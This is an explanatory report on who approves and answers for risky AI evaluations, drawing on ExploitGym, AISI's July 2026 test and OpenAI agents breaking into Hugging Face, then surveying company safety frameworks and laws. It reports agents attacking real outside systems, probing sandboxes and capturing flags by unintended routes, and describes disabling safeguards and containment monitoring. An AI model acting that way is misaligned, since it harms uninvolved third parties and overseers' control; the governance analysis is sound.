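# Who approves the autonomy and risk of AI evaluations: engineers, leadership and accountability

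## The decisions that make up an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate their models before release, and universities and government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also run tests. Many evaluations could not hurt anyone, because the model answers a set of questions and a program marks the answers. Approval becomes important for dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes these from alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The distinction matters because a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if the person it obeys is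 malicious.

In such a test the model usually works as an agent. Software connects it to tools such as a command line, and it takes a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions. If the agent's computer has any route to the outside world, the agent can affect people who never agreed to take part. This happened in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

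### Why developers switch safeguards off

Released models have safeguards that block or discourage harmful behaviour. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor the exchange and stop it if it becomes dangerous. Both interfere with capability tests, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an appeal to AI companies to publish more of their safety results, therefore calls for testing models both before any safeguards are added, to expose the worst case, and afterwards, to check that the safeguards work.

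A model's results can differ greatly depending on whether its safeguards are on. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 898 known software flaws and counted how many they could turn into working attacks. With OpenAI's default filters on, its model GPT-5.5 produced none, because the filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had used a tool. With the filters off, it produced 120. From the first result alone, a company would have learned that its filters held, but not what a user could do after getting round them. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it tests without its production classifiers for much the same reason, to measure underlying capability and design safeguards to suit. A reduced-safeguard test is an evaluation of this kind, with some safeguards turned off so that the result shows the model's full capability.

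### One cyber evaluation and its five technical decisions

ExploitGym is a good example because Wang and colleagues describe the set-up in enough detail to follow it from proposal to result. The project began because earlier benchmarks that included exploitation (turning a flaw into an attack) had at most 200 tasks, many of them artificial. Academic researchers designed ExploitGym, which is larger, while staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments. Before the scores could be published, people had to settle five technical matters: the design of the test, the safeguards to disable, the environment, the objective, and the agent's autonomy.

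Designing the test means choosing the tasks, the number of runs and the scoring. Wang and colleagues used real flaws in software, including the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. They chose only flaws that already had a published fix, which limits the damage a leaked attack could do. They allowed one attempt per task. More attempts would give a better estimate of what a model can do, but also more chances for rare behaviour to occur. If an agent does something harmful to outsiders in one run out of a thousand, and the runs are independent, a single pass over 898 tasks has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such run, and ten passes make it almost certain.

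The designers also had to decide whether every task needed to be solvable. They did not have a reference solution for each one and accepted that some might be impossible. OpenAI, which used ExploitGym internally, later counted 198 tasks that no model had solved, though this does not prove that they are insoluble. Impossible tasks may add risk as well as waste time. After one of its own cyber tests went wrong, AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* (2026) that there is good reason to think near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive attempts. It added that this cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

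AI models have several kinds of safeguards, which can be disabled separately. Wang and colleagues worked under programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic lift their filters for approved security research. The models' trained refusals stayed in place, and GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, still declined 36 times. Testing without these refusals requires a "helpful-only" model, one that refuses nothing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they may have to build such a version specially.

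A released product has further safeguards, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. An evaluation team can remove some of these and keep others. A classifier that blocks hacking hides the capability being tested, but an instruction to leave other people's systems alone may hide much less. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and the production software around the model could together cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to below one percent of the baseline. Someone would still have to check whether those instructions lower the capability score, but a team that removes every safeguard out of habit exposes outsiders to more risk than the measurement may require.

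Configuring the environment means deciding what the agent can use and reach. The agent usually runs in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer or part of one. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation into tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can run code), host (whether it can get out of its sandbox into the machine underneath) and network (which outside systems it can contact). In ExploitGym, each agent had a container with four processor cores and could contact only a short list of internet addresses, enough to install standard software. At OpenAI, the tools included a command line, Python, a browser and package installation, and the network rules varied between workloads. Host isolation mainly protects the organisation running the test. Protecting outsiders depends on the network rules and on every shared service the agent can reach, because such a service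 may have its own internet connection.

Another decision is what objective to give the agent. In ExploitGym, each target holds a secret string, the flag, which the agent can obtain only by breaking in. This makes scoring easy, but it rewards any route to the flag. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a flaw other than the one it was supposed to exploit. Wang and colleagues had other AI agents read the record of each successful run and disqualify those that used the wrong route. This check corrects the scores after the run, so it doesn't protect a third party whose server the agent attacks on its way to the flag.

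Granting autonomy means deciding how much the agent may do without a person's approval. The agents in ExploitGym had two hours per task. GPT-5.5 made about 375 model calls on an average task, or about 337,000 over the whole set, too many for anyone to approve individually. Whoever sets the limits beforehand is in effect approving all of those steps. Longer working time also gives a better estimate of what an agent can do. When Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six hours, it kept solving tasks well past the two-hour mark with no clear plateau. OpenAI allowed some of its agents far more reasoning than its products permit, for the same purpose, and found that agents that worked longer were more likely to probe their sandbox. An engineer who extends an agent's work to improve the estimate therefore also raises the risk.

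Under the two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and no other model solved more than 54.

### A network setting that was a risk decision

Much of this is engineering, but some settings also determine how much risk people outside the test will bear. AISI's July 2026 test is the clearest example. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off and the open internet available. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. No agent broke out of the sandbox, because the set-up already gave them internet access.

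AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. A list of permitted addresses, as in ExploitGym, would have allowed most of the downloads, but only the open internet fully reproduces those conditions. Leaving the connection open therefore amounted to a judgement that extra realism was worth some risk to outsiders. AISI says that it had found this trade-off acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The risk grew without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI, one of whose models took part, notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but did not tell them how they could and could not use the internet. AISI now requires a positive case for internet access, which was previously the default.

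### Three organisational decisions

Behind a setting like that lie three decisions about the organisation: who has authority, how much risk is tolerable, and how approval works.

Authority depends on decision rights, the written rules on who may approve, pause, stop or restart an activity. Stop authority, the right to halt a running test without first asking anyone, can belong to someone other than the person who approves the test. One practical reason to separate the roles is that an alarm at night may leave no time to find an executive. Authority can also be split between organisations. In AISI's test, OpenAI and Anthropic owned the classifiers and let AISI switch them off as a trusted testing partner, while AISI controlled the network. The danger came from the combination of the classifier and network settings, and an approver who looked at only one of them could have found it reasonable.

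Risk tolerance is the amount of possible harm an organisation has decided to accept from an activity. For a test, a usable statement of risk tolerance has to cover harm to outsiders as well as to the company, and be specific enough for an engineer to tell when a proposed setting exceeds it. For example, an engineer can apply "no contact with any system whose owner has not agreed", but "acceptable risk" is too vague.

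An organisation's approval structure determines which tests need a fresh decision, who reviews them, and what reopens an old decision. AISI designed its sandboxing guidance for case-by-case decisions between technical leads and senior responsible owners, the British government's term for the officials who answer for projects. An organisation could instead give standing permission for a whole class of tests, which is quicker but becomes outdated when the models change. A spending limit may not trigger senior review of an important test. At the $34.55 per task that Wang and colleagues estimate, a full pass of ExploitGym with GPT-5.5 costs about $31,000. Few large companies would send a bill of that size to the chief executive, so if a firm relies on spending limits to bring important decisions to its leaders, this one will probably never reach them. The structure can also require independent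 review, by people who neither designed the test nor gain from its going ahead, and escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with more authority or a wider view.

### Who takes part, and who answers

An evaluation engineer writes or adapts the tasks, sets the time limits and starts the runs. Infrastructure and security teams build the environment and watch its traffic. In introducing its Engineering Playbook, a guide to building such systems, AISI describes much of this work as invisible and rarely documented. The work includes matching containment to risk and keeping an auditable record of calls to the companies that supply the models. The on-call responder is whoever is on duty when an alarm goes off. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected the teams it alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

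More senior decision-makers may never see how a test is configured. Many developers have some kind of safety committee. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on severe risks, the group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership, headed by the chief executive, can approve or reject the recommendation. The board oversees the leadership, in OpenAI's case through a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, states that this committee can delay a model's release until safety concerns are resolved. That power applies to releases, but a reduced-safeguard test normally happens before any release decision.

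With this many people involved, responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, needs to be distinguished from accountability, the duty to answer for a decision and its result. An engineer may be responsible for entering the network rules correctly, while a director is accountable for the decision to run the test under those rules. If the engineer mistypes an address, the fault lies in the execution, but if the rules were entered correctly and were too loose for the model, the fault lies in the decision.

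Risk tolerance, residual risk and risk acceptance differ in a similar way. Suppose a company's leadership decides that no test may touch an outside system without the owner's consent. This is its risk tolerance. Engineers isolate the test machines, but the security team points out that one shared server still has an internet connection, which the team then restricts and monitors. The chance that something gets through anyway is the residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned protections are in place. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses the term this way: the Safety Advisory Group assesses residual risk and then advises leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Risk acceptance is the last step, in which a named person compares the residual risk with the tolerance and records that the company may take it. Usually that person is also the risk owner, who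 is accountable for the risk and for keeping it within the tolerance.

An engineer can start a test without that final sign-off. The residual risk is just as large as it would be with a signature, but nobody with authority over the company's risk tolerance has reviewed it. Which of these decisions can an organisation properly leave to the engineers who build and run a test, which must its leaders make themselves, and who should be accountable when a test harms someone outside the organisation?

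## What AI companies' safety policies say about who decides

Developers partly answer this question in their frontier safety policies, the published rules by which they manage severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and new laws increasingly use these policies to hold the companies to account. A policy can specify who approves a model's release without specifying who approves a dangerous test of the same model months earlier. OpenAI's two main policies, for example, make the chief executive, or a delegate, responsible for accepting the residual risk of a release, but neither names anyone who must approve a test with reduced safeguards.

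### How OpenAI decides on a release

Under Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025), a release decision begins with staff running automated tests and compiling the results in a Capabilities Report. They look for three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the Critical threshold could open an unprecedented one.

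The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well each one works, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, which expressly include accepting residual risk. The risk owner for a release is therefore fairly clear. The main uncertainty is who the delegate would be, since the framework sets no minimum rank and doesn't require OpenAI to publish the name.

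The advisory group has little power of its own. Leadership appoints its members and chair to renewable one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". A reasonable argument for this design is that one person clearly answers for the result and a committee can't block an urgent decision by failing to agree. But the group's members depend on the person they advise for their seats, and if that person ignores a warning, only the board can intervene.

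The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and it is the only body in the framework that can overrule the chief executive. However, leadership doesn't have to bring any particular decision to the committee beforehand. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't list decisions that directors must see, so much of the board's oversight depends on what directors think to ask for.

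### The dispute over the preparedness team

The advisory group relies on evidence that other people collect, and OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to collect it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

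Both accounts say that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, which Constantin notes OpenAI does not contest. They disagree over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The arrangement was not entirely new. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that when the head of preparedness stepped down in April 2025, a spokesperson said several teams already shared the preparedness work and the Safety Advisory Group now handled all governance. OpenAI did not fill the post until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

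None of this changed anyone's formal authority, because the framework gives the Preparedness team no power to make decisions itself. But it may have changed what the decision-makers learn, because someone still has to consider a model's hacking ability and the test network together before a test starts. If the Financial Times is right, the advisory group is now the lowest level that reliably does this, but its formal duties concern deployments.

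### A required test with no named approver

OpenAI's framework requires evaluators to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, by using the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for "deep dives", which include attacks by human experts and tests by outside organisations. But the framework does not specify who approves the conditions of such a test, including the network access, the working time and which protections stay on.

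OpenAI's framework applies to new or updated deployments, including every frontier model the company plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. OpenAI may also apply the framework to a version of a model partway through training if it forecasts a severe risk at that stage. Capability tests supply the evidence for decisions under the framework, so the chief executive may read the results of a test that nobody senior had to approve.

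Two other provisions nearly fill the gap. For models at the High threshold, OpenAI requires a formal process for changing its systems and says more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. Opening a test network to the internet might qualify, if someone has first classified that network as critical. The framework also requires protections against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. An evaluation with hundreds of agents is large, but OpenAI does not define whether a test counts as a deployment, so an engineer could reasonably read the rule narrowly and start the test without asking anyone.

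The framework also gives that engineer no usable risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-in at one outside company falls far below that. OpenAI says its wider safety measures also address smaller harms, but this framework sets no limit on what a test may do to an outsider.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and presents the new document as a public account of the relevant parts. The new policy sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers risk acceptance more fully, committing OpenAI to record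 why it considers a model's risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Such a record might have prompted AISI to revisit its agents' internet access sooner.

This policy has the same gap. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. If the residual risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence does not identify who approves it, and OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of governance. A line on security has models run in a sandbox with restricted outgoing connections "by default", which allows exceptions, but it does not specify who can grant them.

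The policy does assign some duties above the level of individual staff. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The Safety and Security Committee sees material changes to the policy. These provisions identify who must answer to a regulator, but not who makes day-to-day decisions such as whether an agent gets a browser.

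### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by late November, so Version 2 remains the latest public text.

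The delay matters because OpenAI did not design Version 2 for the models it now has. In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before reaching one. It also wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate protections for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* later disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, put the largest planned run on hold, and suspended many Astra workloads. Other Astra training and evaluations went ahead in environments that met new, stricter standards.

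Whether that was consistent with the framework depends on whether the new standards count as the protections OpenAI had promised to specify, and on whether "may meet" the threshold counts as meeting it. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, which would favour counting "may meet" as meeting it. Version 2 has no Critical standard for comparison. Somebody at OpenAI must have decided that the work could continue, but an outsider can't tell from either policy who did.

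The September proposals for safety cases come closer to the conditions under which models are trained and tested. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI's version, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes, concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. It rests on three supports:

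- alignment training, so that the model does not learn to cheat for reward;
- containment, which includes attacking the sandbox and every service the model can touch in order to find weaknesses;
- monitoring, with records that nobody can alter and an alarm that pauses the run and alerts the person on call.

One of OpenAI's recommended containment measures is itself a dangerous test, in which versions of the model taken from frontier training runs are used to attack the company's own sandboxes, "subject to a safety analysis". No other document discussed here comes as close to requiring a risk decision before a particular test. Yet the published guidelines, as The Indian Express reports them, do not identify who must accept the analysis or the wider safety case. If its writers can accept it themselves, a safety case is useful as a checklist, but it constrains them only when someone else can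 reject it. The guidelines also exclude internal and external deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced. It divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train, test and use the model in sandboxed environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and the model may have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages and code. External deployment makes it available to customers and the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

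The stages improve on a policy built around release because they cover the research period. OpenAI disclosed in the same post that it now also trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. But a reduced-safeguard test normally takes place during the research stage, so the review at the end of that stage comes too late to approve it.

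OpenAI states that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access, which could include the conditions of a test. These determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. As worded, this would be true whether the group reviewed all of them or none. In Version 2, by contrast, the group must review every deployment within the framework's scope. The weaker wording has an innocent explanation, since a research organisation makes too many small determinations for a committee of senior leaders to read them all. A rule could address this by listing the determinations that must go to the group, such as those about any test that combines disabled safeguards with a network connection.

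### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The officer also approved relevant training and deployment decisions, received reports that staff were breaking the policy, and had to notify the board of any breach that posed a material risk. The board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that selects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these arrangements may have changed.

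The officer formally has a stronger position than OpenAI's advisory group, because a named individual shares the decision instead of advising on it. How much stronger depends on whether the officer can refuse the chief executive and keep the job. Because breaches must be reported to the board, directors also receive information they have not asked for. Neither arrangement covered the approval of individual tests. Under the 2025 policy, evaluators were asked to minimise refusals when measuring capability, much as they are at OpenAI, and the officer had authority over training and deployment.

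Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a critical capability level (Google's term for a danger threshold) could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. Google named several internal councils that might make this decision but did not specify which would do so in a given case. It has since revised the framework.

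| Policy | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule, and what the board sees | Who approves a reduced-safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Staff report; Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or delegate | Board can reverse; its committee can demand reports | Not named, though the framework requires such tests |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Advisory group and outside experts inform the decision | As in the Preparedness Framework | Committee and Irish directors see material policy changes | Not named |
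| OpenAI, three-stage post (November 2026) | Safety review before each new stage | Not named in the passage on oversight | Advisory group "may" review; board committee may oversee | Not named; the review governs moves between stages |
| Anthropic, May 2025 version (since replaced) | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board approves policy changes and hears of material breaches | Not named; the officer approves training and deployment |
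| Google DeepMind, February 2025 version (since replaced) | Staff prepare a safety case | A corporate governance body | No specific role for the parent company's board | Not named; approval concerns release |

### Whether companies follow their policies

Outside experts have begun to grade these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, assesses all twelve against 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The criteria come from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Applying them to every company makes the companies comparable and shows which commitments are missing. But governance is only one of the four areas, so a company could earn a fair total even if its policy is weak on who decides. The assessment also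 predates OpenAI's second policy and its November post.

Grading a safety policy does not show what the company does in practice. In the July attack, for example, monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. For fifteen months before the attack, the Preparedness Framework had listed an AI monitor among the possible protections against a misaligned model. OpenAI may not have broken any rule, since the list is illustrative and concerns deployments. But someone grading the text would have found monitoring in it and had no way to learn that a major test was running without it.

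OpenAI employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. The company promises to investigate reports and correct any violations it finds, but the framework does not commit it to publishing the outcome. An outsider checking for violations would need access to the records and to the people who made the decisions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to offer this in September 2026, when he pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November for a first phase, which the company also links to its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on the task, these embedded assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems,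 and can talk to some of the researchers responsible.

Their assignments are narrower than the pledge suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the terms in his newsletter, thezvi. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, rather than carry out the broader survey it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and can't publish results about models that remain internal. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

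Other critics focus on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage engineers from reporting that a test had gone ahead without proper approval.

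Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired make a similar complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. The published terms support the researchers' main point, though dismissed employees have reasons to think badly of a former employer. An assessor who is given a list of approved contacts and cannot see internal messages does not have an employee's access.

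OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio reports that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Apollo's terms also contain some protection. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may publish the refusal.

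Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how evaluation results inform release decisions. The announced subjects do not include who authorised the evaluations.

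## What laws, standards and lawsuits say about who answers for a test

A company writes its own safety policy, so it can avoid naming who approves a dangerous test. Laws and standards limit this to some extent. Some create duties before any harm occurs, such as making a particular executive responsible for a severe risk. Others apply afterwards, when a court decides whether a company must pay or change how it works.

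### The European Union's four roles

The European Union has the most detailed rules for dividing responsibility. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are severe risks that could spread widely through society. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

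Signatories promise in Commitment 8 of that chapter to define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, from the board to the operational teams. The Code separates four roles and suggests who should hold each. It does not apply these roles to individual tests, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Role | Suggested holder | What the holder would do for a reduced-safeguard test |
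|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Approve the limits for this kind of test, and ask to see exceptions and incidents |
| Ownership: managing the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, with managers below them responsible for parts of it | Accept the residual risk, or let a manager accept it within set limits |
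| Support and monitoring: assessing risks and checking how the owners manage them | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | Review the disabled safeguards and the network access together, and check that monitoring works before the test starts |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | An internal audit function, with outside auditors where appropriate | Examine past tests to see who approved them and whether the planned protections were running |

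A head of research is a practical owner for the risk their work creates because they control the timetable, budget and staff, and can delay a test or pay for better containment. But they also want results and may accept too much danger to get them. The Code addresses this conflict of interest by having an executive from outside research and product development monitor how the owner manages the risk. Banks use a similar arrangement, often called the "three lines" model, in which business managers own their risks, a separate risk department challenges them, and auditors check both.

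Under this arrangement, a manager might approve routine tests within limits that an executive has set, and engineers would configure and run them. The manager would have to send any test that exceeded those limits upwards. The executive would remain the risk owner in either case.

The Code does not settle what happens when the two executives disagree. It gives one of them the job of supporting and monitoring, without a veto, so a head of research could presumably go ahead over a risk officer's objection unless the company's own rules prevented it. It does require signatories to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to maintain a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk. This bears on the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, because a company can spread the work of gathering evidence across departments and still follow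 the Code, provided someone outside research has the resources to put the evidence together.

It is also unclear whether EU law covers tests run before a model's release. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but signatories to the Code agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including its development. A company could argue, with some support from the wording, that the exclusion covers a test of an unreleased model. The European Commission could reply, also with some support, that the company intends to sell the model and is running the test as part of the risk assessment that the Act demands.

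### What NIST expects of executives

The United States has no comparable federal law, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary standard in 2023, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. Under the framework, an organisation's executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. Because this includes development, it covers reduced-safeguard tests, which OpenAI's own rules on approval leave out.

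NIST also recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, determine and record their risk tolerance, and assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An organisation that did this for its evaluations would settle most questions about authority before a test, because its engineers would know whom to ask, what limit applied and who could stop the run.

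However, the framework leaves the answers to each organisation. It does not set a risk tolerance, and "executive leadership" could mean the chief executive or a vice-president. Its provision on recording residual risk mentions the buyers and users of an AI system, but Hugging Face was neither a buyer nor a user of the models that attacked it in July 2026. Other parts of the framework cover effects on outside organisations and society, so a company that wanted to apply NIST's advice to a dangerous test could also record the risks to outsiders.

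### Three state laws

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which is much the same as the threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

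SB 53 requires a company to describe its governance but doesn't specify what form that governance must take, so a framework that names no approver for dangerous tests may comply. If a company does publish a rule about who approves them and then breaks it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a precise promise carries more legal risk. It is also unclear whether a test counts as internal use under SB 53, or as a deployment under OpenAI's own policy.

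SB 53 could help an engineer who thinks a test is too dangerous. It requires large developers to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers and breaches of the law, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly report is too slow to stop a test that is about to start, but it could show the board that the approval process is failing.

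New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor can compare a company's records with its published framework and find, for example, that a test went ahead without a required signature. But this kind of audit only checks whether a company followed its own rules, so the auditor would find no violation if the framework didn't require a signature.

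### Why California's reporting rule missed the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of SB 53, but the law barely applied to it. Large developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On KQED's reading, an incident counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The attack injured nobody, and a break-in at one company falls far short of the law's threshold for catastrophe.

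KQED is probably right about the result, but the exclusion is narrower than its summary suggests. The law also makes an incident reportable, even without an injury, if a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to this category, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't fit. The state would still have to prove both the deception and the higher risk.

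Even if the duty had applied, the public might have learned nothing, because the report goes to a state office. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED found no equivalent rule for containment failures at AI companies. It noted in July that only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed such failures, though others may have had failures they didn't disclose. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that there is more work to do. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has asked California to toughen a safety law.

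### The White House Accord

The federal government responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee and the auditor resemble the oversight and assurance roles in the EU Code.

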